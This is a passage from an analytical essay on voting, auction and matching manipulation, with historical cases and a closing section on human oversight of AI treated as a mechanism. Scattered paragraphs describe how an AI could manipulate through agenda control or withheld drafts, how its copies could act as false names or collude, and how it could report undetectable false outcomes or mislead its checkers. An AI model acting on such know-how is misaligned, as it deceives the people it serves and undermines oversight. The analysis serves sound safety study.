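| Proposal 2 | $0 | $102 | $1 | $197 | Voters 2 and 3 |
| Proposal 3 | $1 | $0 | $2 | $297 | Voters 1 and 3 |

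Each proposal gives two voters more than the one before, so each wins a majority. After three votes, the voters have $3 between them.

The chair needs a lot of freedom and information to do this. Feld, Grofman and Miller point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989) that she must know everyone's preferences, and the voters must be willing to act on tiny differences. If her supporters demanded $50 more each time instead of $1, three similar proposals would leave her with $150. Feld and colleagues also show that moving a group towards the centre of opinion is much easier than moving it away. When the voters nearly have a compromise that no other proposal can beat, leading them to an extreme outcome may take an impractically long agenda, or one that swings wildly from side to side.

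Foresight can also protect the voters if the chair has to announce all her proposals in advance. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that she then can't obtain any outcome that is "covered" by the status quo. Option x covers option y if a majority prefers x to y, and every option that beats x also beats y. In the example, the status quo covers Proposal 3, because any option that beats $100 each must give at least two voters more than $100, so it also beats $1, $0 and $2.

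This protection disappears if the chair can write each proposal after seeing the previous vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who does this for a known number of rounds and can't commit to future proposals. The analysis works backwards from the final round, when the chair can offer two of the three voters a dollar more than whatever they are due to receive and take the third voter's share.

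In the example, suppose there are three rounds and the voters know how the chair will choose between equally good proposals. If they reject Proposal 1, she will use the two remaining rounds to get them to Proposal 2. If they accept it, she will get them to Proposal 3. Voters 1 and 3 each receive a dollar more under Proposal 3 than under Proposal 2, so both vote for Proposal 1, even though it offers Voter 3 nothing. The same two voters then pass the other proposals. They could have kept $100 each by rejecting every proposal, but in the last round two voters would always gain by breaking a pact to do so.

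Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium if every other outcome has an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. This condition almost always holds with three or more issues, and whenever she can attach payments to a proposal. It usually fails with one or two issues, so a chair can gain by bundling a decision with an unrelated one, even one that is already settled.

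The standard defence in Anglo-American parliamentary procedure is to put the status quo in the final vote. The chair can then get only outcomes that beat the status quo directly, so in the example she would keep $98 instead of $297. But how much this helps the voters depends on what the status quo gives them. If it gave them nothing, the chair could offer two of them $1 each and keep $298.

Other defences have costs too:

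- Giving every voter a veto would protect the $100 shares, but any one voter could then block an improvement. Raising the majority threshold without going that far may not help. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, finds that a higher threshold can let the chair extract more when voters have private information and she keeps proposing until something passes.
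- Allowing unlimited reconsideration severely limits the chair's power, according to earlier work that Ali and colleagues discuss. But a legislature has to settle a year's budget by some date.
- Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) considers voting on one issue at a time. This prevents bundling, and if preferences on each issue are single-peaked, the median position can't be beaten. But voters can no longer trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

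### Adding and removing candidates

In the simplified Florida election from earlier, Gore would have beaten Bush by 51% to 49% without Nader on the ballot, so someone who wanted Bush to win had a reason to help Nader stand. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1992) studied a chair who knows every voter's ranking and can change who stands or who votes. They called a voting rule immune to a type of control if that control can never turn the chair's candidate from a loser into the sole winner. A rule that isn't immune is vulnerable if a fast method can recognise when the control would work, and resistant if recognising this is NP-hard.

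They compared plurality with Condorcet voting, which elects the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, or nobody if no candidate does.

| What the chair does | Plurality | Condorcet voting |
|---|---|---|
| Adds candidates | resistant | immune |
| Removes candidates | resistant | vulnerable |
| Holds a preliminary vote among some candidates | resistant | vulnerable |
| Adds voters | vulnerable | resistant |

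Under Condorcet voting, adding candidates cannot make a losing candidate win, because a candidate who loses to someone head-to-head still loses to that person when others join. But there may be no winner, as in the A, B, C cycle.

Under plurality, a spoiler may take votes from the chair's candidate as well as from the main rival. The chair must add enough spoilers to bring the rival down, but if she adds too many, a third candidate wins. Bartholdi and colleagues construct an election with five possible spoilers in which only one of the 32 combinations works. A computer could test all 32 instantly, and even twenty spoilers give only about a million combinations. Worst-case hardness is therefore as weak a defence here as it is against false ballots.

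The chair can also use a fast method to choose the order of a series of head-to-head votes. She draws an arrow from each candidate to everyone that candidate beats. If she can follow the arrows from her favourite to every other candidate, her favourite can win when she introduces the candidates in order, from the most steps away to the fewest. In the cycle, C beats A and A beats B, so the order B, A, C elects C.

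Some rules resist more kinds of control than plurality does. Bucklin voting counts first places, then adds second places, and so on until someone has a majority. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) lists it as resistant to adding candidates and to adding voters when the chair wants a particular candidate to win. If she only wants to stop a candidate from winning, she can easily work out which voters to add.

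An AI system that drafts options for a committee could have either kind of power even if it can't vote. If it writes one shortlist, it can include spoilers or leave out strong options. If it writes a new proposal after each vote, it is in the same position as the chair that Ali and colleagues studied. In both cases, it would need to know or predict the members' preferences.

McKelvey's theorem doesn't apply to an AI that drafts for one person with consistent preferences, because those preferences contain no cycle to exploit. If she accepts a new draft only when she prefers it to the last one, she can't end up with a worse draft than she started with. But she may end up with a much worse draft than she could have had, because the AI can withhold the ones she would have liked best.

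### False names

Suppose a seller auctions two items using Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which charge each winner for the loss she causes the other bidders. A rival bids 2 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. You value the pair at 1.5, so you lose if you bid honestly.

Now suppose you enter under two names, and each bids 2 for a different item. Your names win, because their bids total 4. To set the first name's payment, the seller works out the best total the others could have had without it, which is 2, from either your second name or the rival. With the first name present, the others still get 2, because your second name wins its item. The first name therefore pays nothing. The same is true of the second, so you get both items for free, although the rival valued them more.

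Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if bidding honestly under a single name is a dominant strategy. They show that VCG auctions are not false-name-proof, because a bidder can gain by using several names even without overstating her values. In their example, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival values only the pair, at 12. She wins both items for 12 under one name, but if she bids 7 for each item under a different name, she pays 5 for each and saves 2.

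They also prove that no auction can both be false-name-proof and always give the items to the bidders who value them most. Suppose an auction did both, and a rival values the pair at 12:

1. If two separate bidders each value a different item at 10, they should both win. Either one would still win with a value just above 2, and would refuse to pay more than that. Since bidders can't gain by lying, neither can be charged more than about 2 when her value is 10.
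2. A single bidder who values each item at 10 could pose as those two bidders. The auction therefore can't charge her more than about 4 for the pair, or she would gain by splitting her bid.
3. A bidder who values each item at only 5 should lose to the rival, because 10 is less than 12. But she can claim to value each item at 10 and win both for about 4. The auction therefore isn't strategyproof, which is a contradiction.

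The problem arises because the rival wants both items or neither. Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG payments are false-name-proof if the items are gross substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a bidder who wants an item at some set of prices still wants it if only the other prices rise. Identical items meet this condition when each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives another condition, which is that an extra item adds less to the other bidders' combined value the more items they already have. But a seller may not know whether these conditions hold.

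The seller could instead sell the pair as one lot in a second-price auction, where a second name is useless. But if two people each value one of the items at 7 and the rival values the pair at 12, the rival wins the lot, although splitting it between the other two would have created a value of 14. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction that is safe against false names and did better than a single lot in simulations, but it doesn't guarantee the best allocation either. Checking identities would address the cause, but it takes effort, excludes people who can't prove who they are and sacrifices anonymity.

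In an election, someone who registers under a second name gets a second vote. One person with a thousand accounts has the power of a coalition of a thousand voters, without needing anyone else to follow the plan.

The results on false names apply to an AI that runs in many copies if the copies pursue the same goal and each can register as a participant. The proofs don't depend on whether a name belongs to a person, a company or a program. But copying the AI doesn't necessarily add bidders or voters, because an institution can give each verified owner one account and treat all of that owner's copies as one participant.

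### Bidding rings

Separate bidders can achieve similar effects by colluding. Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value an item at $10, $8 and $3. If they bid honestly, the first wins and pays $8. If the second agrees to stay out, the first pays $3, and the two can share the $5 she saves.

This agreement is stable once the first bidder has paid her partner to stay out. She still bids $10, so if he broke his promise, he would have to pay $10 for something worth $8 to him. In a first-price auction, she gains from the deal only if she bids much less than she otherwise would. But if she bids just over $3, he can bid slightly more and make nearly $5. A seller who worries about collusion therefore has a reason to use a first-price auction, even though bidders then have to guess what their rivals will bid.

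The ring's members have their own design problem, because they have to decide who should win and how to share the savings. If the second bidder's share depends on how much he says the item is worth to him, he has a reason to exaggerate.

VCG payments are also vulnerable to collusion. In the last section's committee example, a wins if everyone is honest, but Voters 2 and 3 both prefer c to a. If they both claim that c is worth $100 to them, c wins. Neither pays anything, because c would still win if either one's report were removed. Both are better off, although c has the lowest true total value of the three options. But Voter 3 is taking a risk, because if Voter 2 reports honestly, c still wins and Voter 3 has to pay $8.

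Someone who controlled both votes would not face that risk, and neither would two copies of an AI that could rely on each other to follow the plan. But a false-name-proof mechanism, which protects against false names, may not protect against groups. A mechanism is group-strategyproof if coalitions can't gain by misreporting together, and Yokoo and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other.

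Sellers have two simple defences against rings. A reserve price of $6 would limit the ring's saving to $2 in the auction above, but the item would go unsold if nobody valued it at $6 or more. The seller can also keep the winner's identity secret, which makes it harder for ring members to tell who broke the agreement. But secrecy also makes it easier for the auctioneer to cheat.

### Credible auctions

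A bidder who offers $100 in a sealed second-price auction and has to pay $99 will assume that someone else bid $99. If the next bid was only $60, the auctioneer has made an extra $39, and the bidder has no way to tell. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) cite a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to charging an elderly postal bidder his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. They also cite reports that online advertising auctioneers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

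In their model, the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately. Each bidder sees only his own exchange with the auctioneer, whether he won and what he paid. A deviation from the rules is "safe" if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that some set of values for the other bidders would have led to the same observations under the rules. An auction is credible if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer a higher expected payoff than following the rules.

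Akbarpour and Li consider auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and in which only the winner pays. They assume that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which meets a standard regularity condition. Such an auction can have any two of three properties, but not all three.

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
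| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

The conflict arises because honest bidding can be a dominant strategy only if the winner's payment depends on the other bids. If those bids are sealed, the auctioneer sees them all before naming the payment, so she can overstate it. In a first-price auction, the winner knows what he should pay because it is his own bid. The risk that an operator will cheat also limits the use of the revelation principle, because a mechanism that asks people to report their types may give a dishonest operator too much information.

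In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could pretend that a rival is still bidding, but the real bidder might then quit, leaving the item unsold. Suppose there are two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reserve price of 0.5. One quits at 0.6. The auctioneer can sell to the other at 0.6, or invent bids until the price reaches 0.7. The remaining bidder's value is between 0.6 and 1, so he stays until 0.7 with probability 0.75. The fake bids would bring in 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 on average, which is less than 0.6.

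The reserve price is essential here. Without it, if the first bidder quit at 0.2, pushing the price to 0.5 would bring in about 0.31 on average. With the best reserve, fake bids above it are never profitable on average. This defence requires bidders to take part in many rounds, which is too slow for some advertising auctions that have to finish within milliseconds.

A seller with private information can cheat even in a first-price auction. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, give an example with two bidders, each of whom values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7, and only she knows which. The rules require her to accept bids of 1 or 5/3 if her cost is 0, and only bids of 2 if it is 0.7.

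Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 5/3. She can then tell the second bidder that she will accept only 2. Half the time he agrees, and otherwise she still has the first offer, so she makes 11/6 on average instead of 5/3. Neither bidder can detect this. Bidders who expect such tricks will bid less, so being unable to commit to not using them eventually costs her money.

Banchio and colleagues prove that no sealed-bid auction can be both credible and revenue-maximising in their general model, where costs and values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An ascending auction can be both, because the seller can always go back to the first bidder and ask for more. Announcing the minimum price publicly would also solve this problem for the first-price auction, but public announcements aren't always practical, and the seller might make a deal with one bidder beforehand.

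An auctioneer can also enter false bids. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) studies this cheating in a model where bidders correctly see what other participants do, but those participants may be fake. Among revenue-maximising auctions, only the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, meets the paper's strongest standard. It has the same drawback as a first-price auction, since bidders have to guess how long they can wait.

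Cryptography can partly resolve the trilemma. In the deferred revelation auction, bidders submit locked bids that they can't change, and open them only after everyone has submitted. Deposits make it costly for an auctioneer to submit fake bids and leave the inconvenient ones unopened. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), later researchers extended this auction to some sales with several winners. In those sales it is credible, strategyproof and revenue-maximising under certain conditions on the distribution of values, but it loses credibility when the restrictions on who can win together are more complicated.

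Akbarpour and Li note that the auctioneer in their model could be any mediator, such as an authority that assigns children to schools. An AI that administers a procedure through separate private conversations would fit the model well. To find a safe deviation, it would need to know the rules and what each participant can observe. It wouldn't need to be persuasive, because the rules could have produced the false outcome it reports.

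But the trilemma assumes that the operator wants revenue, and an AI might want something else. In a sealed first-price auction, an operator who wants a particular bidder to win can tell everyone else that they lost, even if one of them bid more. Each loser will assume that the winner's bid was higher. This deviation is safe but reduces revenue, so an auction that is credible when the operator wants revenue may not be when she has a favourite.

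Having all bidders announce their bids publicly and at the same time would prevent this, because anyone could check the result. It would also let members of a bidding ring see whether their partners had kept their promises.

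## What people who gamed real institutions knew

Some institutions have left records detailed enough to show who gamed them, what those people gained and what they had to know. These records are useful because it is hard to tell from theory alone how much theory people need to exploit a real rule.

### Ranking schools in Boston

Until 2005, parents in Boston ranked up to five public schools for their child, and the district filled the seats in rounds. In the first round, it looked only at first choices. If more parents ranked a school first than it had seats, siblings of current pupils and children within walking distance had priority for many of the seats, and a lottery decided who got the rest. In the second round, the district offered any remaining seats to children whose parents had ranked those schools second, and so on.

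A child who missed her first choice could find her second already full of children who had ranked it first, even if she had higher priority there than they did. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) calls a school overdemanded if more children rank it first than it has seats. Such a school fills up in the first round, so nobody who ranks it second can get in. A child who wastes her second choice this way is also less likely to get her third, which may have filled up with children who ranked it second.

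The West Zone Parents Group, an association of about 180 members, had worked out how to rank schools strategically by 2003. According to the minutes of its introductory meeting that October, parents could either find a school they liked that had places to spare and rank it first, or rank a popular school first and a less popular one second as a "safe" choice. Members also emailed each other to find out how much competition to expect. One parent asked whether many others were putting the Philbrick school first. Another replied that two or three siblings of current pupils would probably take places, and that at least two other people planned to rank it first.

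The district made this easier. Its guide advised parents to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of their "first choice", and it published the number of seats and applicants at each school in the previous year.

The Lyndon was a popular elementary school with 50 places. In the 2001–02 applications, 151 children ranked it first, but only 45 ranked it second. District staff doubted at first that parents were ranking schools strategically. When the economists asked whether every family near the Lyndon ranked it first, the staff replied that of course they didn't, because you couldn't get in without priority.

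Parents were less careful with schools that accepted children from the whole city. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats and 618 first-choice applicants, yet another 536 children ranked it second and 388 ranked it third, with no chance of a place. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues point out that these parents had no neighbourhood group to advise them. The argument against ranking the Lyndon second also applies to the Timilty, so a parent who knew it as a general result could have avoided both mistakes without local advice.

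Of the 15,135 students in the study, 2,910 ranked overdemanded schools first and second, and 782 of these got no school that they had listed. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues reran the assignment, 63 of the 782 would have got a listed school if they had left out their second choice. Leaving out the first choice instead would have helped 308, but listing it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a popular first choice may be worth the gamble.

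Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, worked out who gains when some families play strategically and others report honestly. In one of their examples, three schools have one seat each:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ranking | B, A, C | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| Priority at school A | second | first | third |
| Priority at school B | third | second | first |

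Families 1 and 2 are strategic, and Family 3 always reports honestly. Family 1 can see that it will lose school B to Family 2, so it ranks A first and gets it. Family 2 truthfully ranks B first and gets it. Family 3 loses A to Family 1, then finds B full, although it had the highest priority there, and ends up at C, its last choice. If Family 3 had been strategic, it would have ranked B first and taken the seat from Family 2, so Family 2 benefits from Family 3's honesty.

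Strategic families therefore have a reason to keep the rule. Pathak and Sönmez prove that in the best equilibrium for strategic families, each of them does at least as well as under the strategyproof rule that Boston later adopted. They also prove that when another family becomes strategic, those that already were never gain and may lose. This may explain why, at a public hearing in 2005, the leader of the parents' group opposed changing the rule and asked for more resources to help parents make informed choices. But *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large random markets where many students share the same priority, many honest students prefer the old rule and many strategic ones prefer the new one.

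Theorists had a much larger part in fixing the rule. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues write in *The Boston Public School Match* that a *Boston Globe* reporter contacted them after two of them published a theoretical paper on school choice in 2003. The reporter's article led to a meeting with the district, which gave them its data. In July 2005, the Boston School Committee voted to replace the rule with deferred acceptance.

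Under deferred acceptance, each child applies to her first choice, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and a school drops a child if someone with higher priority applies. A child loses nothing by trying for a popular school first, so honesty is a dominant strategy. In the example, Family 3 would get B, Family 1 would get A and Family 2 would get C. One of the superintendent's arguments for the change was that it would protect parents who didn't strategise or did it badly.

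Others had gamed this kind of rule before Boston's parents did. Several British regions had used similar rules since the 1960s to assign medical graduates to their first jobs, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that each region abandoned its scheme after participants gamed it.

### Signals in the spectrum auctions

Bidders in the US radio spectrum auctions had much more expert help. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began selling licences for wireless services in 1994. Before the first sales, the telephone company Pacific Bell hired the auction theorists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who proposed much of the format that the FCC adopted. Other companies also hired theorists.

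In a simultaneous ascending auction, the FCC sells many licences at once. Bidders can raise the price of any licence in each round, and the auction ends after a round with no new bids. After every round, the FCC published each bid and the bidder's name.

Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied a sale of 1,479 licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. They had earlier advised the US Department of Justice on collusion in these auctions. They found that some bidders used the last three digits of their bids to send messages. Every market had a number, and a bidder could end a bid of several hundred thousand dollars with that number at almost no extra cost.

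USWest and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market 378. McLeod held the high bid in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, with Rochester's market number as the last three digits. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back, $58,000 more than its earlier bid. Three rounds later, McLeod bid for Rochester again, and USWest then bid $62,378 for a licence in Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading with $56,000. McLeod recovered Marshalltown for $69,000 but stopped bidding for Rochester, and USWest won it.

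Theory can explain why bidders would rather divide licences than compete for them. Cramton and Schwartz discuss a model with two identical items and two bidders. Each bidder values the second item as much as the first, and the bidders' values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If both compete for both items until one gives up, a bidder with value v wins both when her rival's value is lower, and pays the rival's value for each. Her expected gain is therefore v²/100. If each bidder settles for one item at the start, the price stays at zero and she gains v. Since v is at most 100, sharing is never worse. For example, a bidder with a value of 80 gains 80 from sharing, compared with an expected 64 from competing.

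The model leaves out how bidders work out who gets what. With hundreds of different licences, bidders had to show which ones they wanted and punish rivals who interfered. To do this with a code in the last three digits of its bids, USWest needed the market numbers, the published bids and a good idea of what McLeod wanted. It also had to notice that the FCC accepted bids specified to the dollar. In a standard auction model, the last three digits of a large bid hardly matter, so the theory gave little reason to look at them.

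How much bidders gained by signalling is unclear. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but these six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks of licences open to large companies, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Yet prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that bidders won after signalling. Cramton and Schwartz suggest this may be because bidders signal mainly where competition is unusually strong, or because the threat of retaliation lowers prices elsewhere too. They warn that their evidence of signalling is circumstantial and that some of the patterns might be coincidence.

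In 1997 the FCC announced a $650,000 fine against one bidder, Mercury PCS, over the digits at the end of its bids. In later auctions it made bidders choose from a short menu of increments, so they could no longer pick the digits freely. They could still retaliate with ordinary bids, since the target can often tell what a punishment is for without a code.

### Strategic voters

Voters have less to gain from strategy than a telephone company does, because a single vote seldom decides an election. Many still seem to consider who can win. *Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2013) estimated from Japanese general-election data that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic. But only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters, or roughly 1–4% of all voters, chose a candidate other than their favourite.

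The two figures can differ so much because a strategic voter often has no reason to abandon her favourite. Xie explains in slides on the study that strategic voters choose as if their own vote will be decisive. In the simplified Florida election from earlier, a strategic voter would consider only Bush and Gore, because Nader was too far behind to win. Even if every voter in that election were strategic, only Nader's supporters would vote against their first choice.

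Kawai and Watanabe say that older research did not separate the two ideas and actually measured how many people voted for someone other than their favourite. *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting* (2011) puts the usual estimate at 5–15% of the electorate. That is still higher than the Japanese figure, but the studies cover different countries and voting systems. The Japanese estimates also depend on a model of how people vote, because nobody can observe voters' true preferences on election day. They are ranges because the model allows more than one outcome.

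To be strategic in this sense, a voter needs a rough idea of which candidates could win, which she can usually get from polls or the last election's result. Knowing the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would not help her identify them.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden preferences because the experimenter assigns them. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran Borda elections with 144 participants at the University of Bonn, nearly all of them undergraduates. Each committee had three members, who gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four options. The members' payments depended on the winner and gave them these rankings:

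| Member | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A | a, b, c, d |
| B | b, a, c, d |
| C | c, b, a, d |

If everyone votes honestly, b wins with 10 points, a has 9 and c has 8. Member A can elect a by reporting a, d, c, b, which leaves a on 9 and cuts b to 8. This false ballot would raise A's payment from 9 to 14 units, a gain of €1.50. In every version of the experiment, Member A knew the others' preferences, and B and C knew only their own.

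When all three voters voted at the same time, only 11% and 17% of informed members in two sets of elections cast a ballot that would have elected option a against honest opponents. In two other sets, voter A voted last and saw the actual ballots. Of the members who could then improve the result by lying, 50% and 52% did so. The rule and the preferences were the same, so seeing the ballots raised the rate of successful lies about threefold or more.

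Members who knew only the preferences had good reason to be cautious. If B swapped the points for a and c, the false ballot would elect c, which was worth only 3 units to A. About a quarter of the uninformed members misreported, although they had no information to exploit. Nearly half of the informed members in these elections ranked their second choice, b, first. This ballot was also false, but its purpose was to protect the result that honest voting would probably have produced. Kube and Puppe interpret it as settling for a good outcome instead of risking a bad one.

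Even with complete information, about half of the members who could profit from a lie didn't lie. Some may have missed the profitable ballot, although there were only 24 possible ballots, and others may have disliked lying or reducing other members' payments. Kube and Puppe regard one half as an upper limit on manipulation in practice, because real elections are more complicated. That seems too strong, since their participants had only small sums at stake and no chance to learn from results. The Boston parents had a child's school at stake and could draw on years of other families' experience.

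Knowing how to respond to other voters doesn't always lead to more lying. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared three voting rules in the laboratory. Best responses and honest votes were both most common under plurality and least common under the Borda count.

### The Beanstalk takeover

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, gave people votes in proportion to what they had deposited, rather than one vote each as on a committee. Its software carried out proposals automatically, and a proposal with two-thirds of the votes could take effect after one day.

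In April 2022, someone submitted a proposal to transfer the project's reserves to an account they controlled. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower takes and repays them within a single transaction. In that transaction, the attacker deposited the money to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the reserves and repaid the loans. The project lost about $180 million in value, and the attacker kept somewhat less than half of that.

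Beanstalk's attacker had to know that the project counted new deposits immediately, that an emergency procedure skipped the usual waiting period, and where to borrow enough money. All of this could be learned from public code and public markets. The attacker needed no theorem to see that someone with two-thirds of the votes can win a two-thirds vote. Researchers had warned in 2020 that flash loans could be used to capture MakerDAO, another project that votes by token, but it isn't known whether the attacker had read that warning.

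The Beanstalk attacker rented voting power for a few seconds and used it to pass a vote with permanent consequences, without misreporting a preference or inventing a false identity. When Beanstalk restarted in August 2022, a group of key holders took over carrying out approved proposals. This fixed the weakness, but users now had to trust the key holders.

### The crowd-voted leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a public ranking, which developers use to advertise their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) described how some large developers gained an advantage without casting false votes.

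The operators let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. Every score contains random error, so the best of many scores tends to be a lucky one. If the scores of 27 equally good models have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Meta's variants differed, so Meta could also choose the one whose style voters liked best.

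Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received a large share of the site's votes and conversations, and that training on such data could greatly improve a model's results on similar questions. A developer can use the data to learn what visitors tend to prefer, including features such as length or a friendly tone that don't make an answer more accurate.

The operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that the paper contained factual errors. They defended keeping the scores of unreleased models off the leaderboard, because the public can't use those models. But they accepted that they should change how they choose which models to show visitors. They had tightened their rules a few weeks earlier, after Meta's high-ranking entry turned out to be a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, not the model Meta had released.

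An AI trained only on mathematics would know from elementary statistics that picking the best of several noisy scores gives an advantage. To know which answers visitors like, it would also need a record of their votes or some other model of human approval.

### Who used the theory

People in Boston and at Beanstalk needed only facts about the institution to game it, and such facts were most of what the bidders needed for their digit codes. Participants in the Bonn elections lied successfully far more often once they could see the ballots, even though the rule and their preferences were the same. Private theoretical advice may have helped some spectrum bidders recognise that sharing licences would pay, but the published evidence doesn't show that their signals came from that advice.

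The people who repaired the rules used published theory more often than the people who gamed them. Boston's economists used it to explain a weakness that parents already knew about and to find a replacement without that weakness. A parent can learn from neighbours that a popular school is a bad second choice, but neighbours are unlikely to come up with deferred acceptance or prove that it is strategyproof. The FCC only had to restrict the digits and Beanstalk only had to stop automatic execution, so neither needed a theorem for its main repair.

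These cases are a biased sample. Economists and other researchers wrote most of the accounts and naturally recorded what researchers contributed. A company that used a theorem to win an auction cheaply would have good reason to keep quiet, and a successful manipulation that nobody noticed would not appear here.

The people in these cases also had knowledge that a newcomer lacks. Boston parents could ask one another what had happened in earlier years, and telephone companies knew their rivals' businesses. Theory could be more useful to a participant who has only a written description of the rules, as it would have been to the parents who ranked the Timilty second. Those parents would still have needed the district's figures to know that the school was overdemanded.

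## Human oversight analysed as a mechanism

AI developers rely on human judgement in two ways. They train a model to give answers that people rate highly, and they have people check the model's work for errors and misconduct. Both are mechanisms, but a different party has a reason to misreport in each. A rater may misstate her opinion to change how the model behaves, and results about voting apply almost directly. The model might mislead the people who check its work, and economists' work on employers and employees is a better guide to that problem than voting theory.

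### Raters who want to steer a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which scores answers to predict the raters' choices, and then trains the AI model to produce high-scoring answers. When raters disagree, the reward model has to combine their opinions, so it works as a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual method ranks answers by their Borda scores, given unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. An answer's Borda score here is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

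The method therefore has the same weakness as the Borda count. A rater can help her favourite answer by falsely saying that its main rival is worse than answers nobody favours.

Keeping raters ignorant of one another's opinions may make lying harder, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares relying on this to relying on obscurity for computer security. In the paper's example, a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. By reporting 0, she can pull the average from 5 to 4. She couldn't lower the median this way, just as members of the drinking-age committee couldn't gain by exaggerating.

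In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) uses Tay to illustrate a more general problem. It considers a robot that watches several people do a task, infers what each of them wants and then acts to maximise their total reward. Gibbard's theorem on rules that involve chance covers any such robot, so somebody may have to act strategically unless one person's demonstration decides everything or only two outcomes are possible.

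A computer can also easily find the best false demonstration under a common family of learning methods, which match the average of what people demonstrate. Suppose two people share a cleaning robot that works ten hours a week. One wants it to spend two hours on the kitchen and the other wants six. If both are honest, the robot spends four. The second person can demonstrate ten hours instead, which brings the average to six. With N people, each wants to demonstrate N times her ideal, minus the sum of the others' demonstrations, or as close to that as she can get.

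Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from actions that matter to the people who perform them. If the second person had to clean the kitchen for ten hours to make her point, she might not bother. Let β be the weight she gives to the direct results of her own action, compared with the robot's. Suppose all outcomes are worth whole numbers to her, and the robot's action is worth at most M. If she does anything other than what suits her best, she loses at least β and gains at most M, so she has no reason to lie if β is greater than M. A smaller β also helps. In a plurality vote with three voters and three options, lying can be worthwhile for a third of possible preferences when β is 0, but for only a ninth when β is 1. An RLHF rater loses almost nothing by lying, because picking the worse of two answers takes one click.

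### What strategyproof training costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a lie that benefits the liar. Two raters judge answers by two features. Rater 1 values only the first and Rater 2 only the second.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total value if both are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
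| Answer b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises total value picks *a*, which gives Rater 1 only 0.5. If she claims to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, *a* seems worth nothing to her. The apparent total for *a* falls to 0.5, so *b* wins and she gets 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by overstating her view on a feature that nobody cares about.

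The paper also proves that full protection against gaming can greatly reduce welfare. With k raters, any strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare, or a tenth with ten raters, however much data it has. The proof treats the model's possible answers as candidates in an election. A strategyproof method must either follow one rater, even if the other nine disagree, or choose between two fixed answers, even if nobody likes either.

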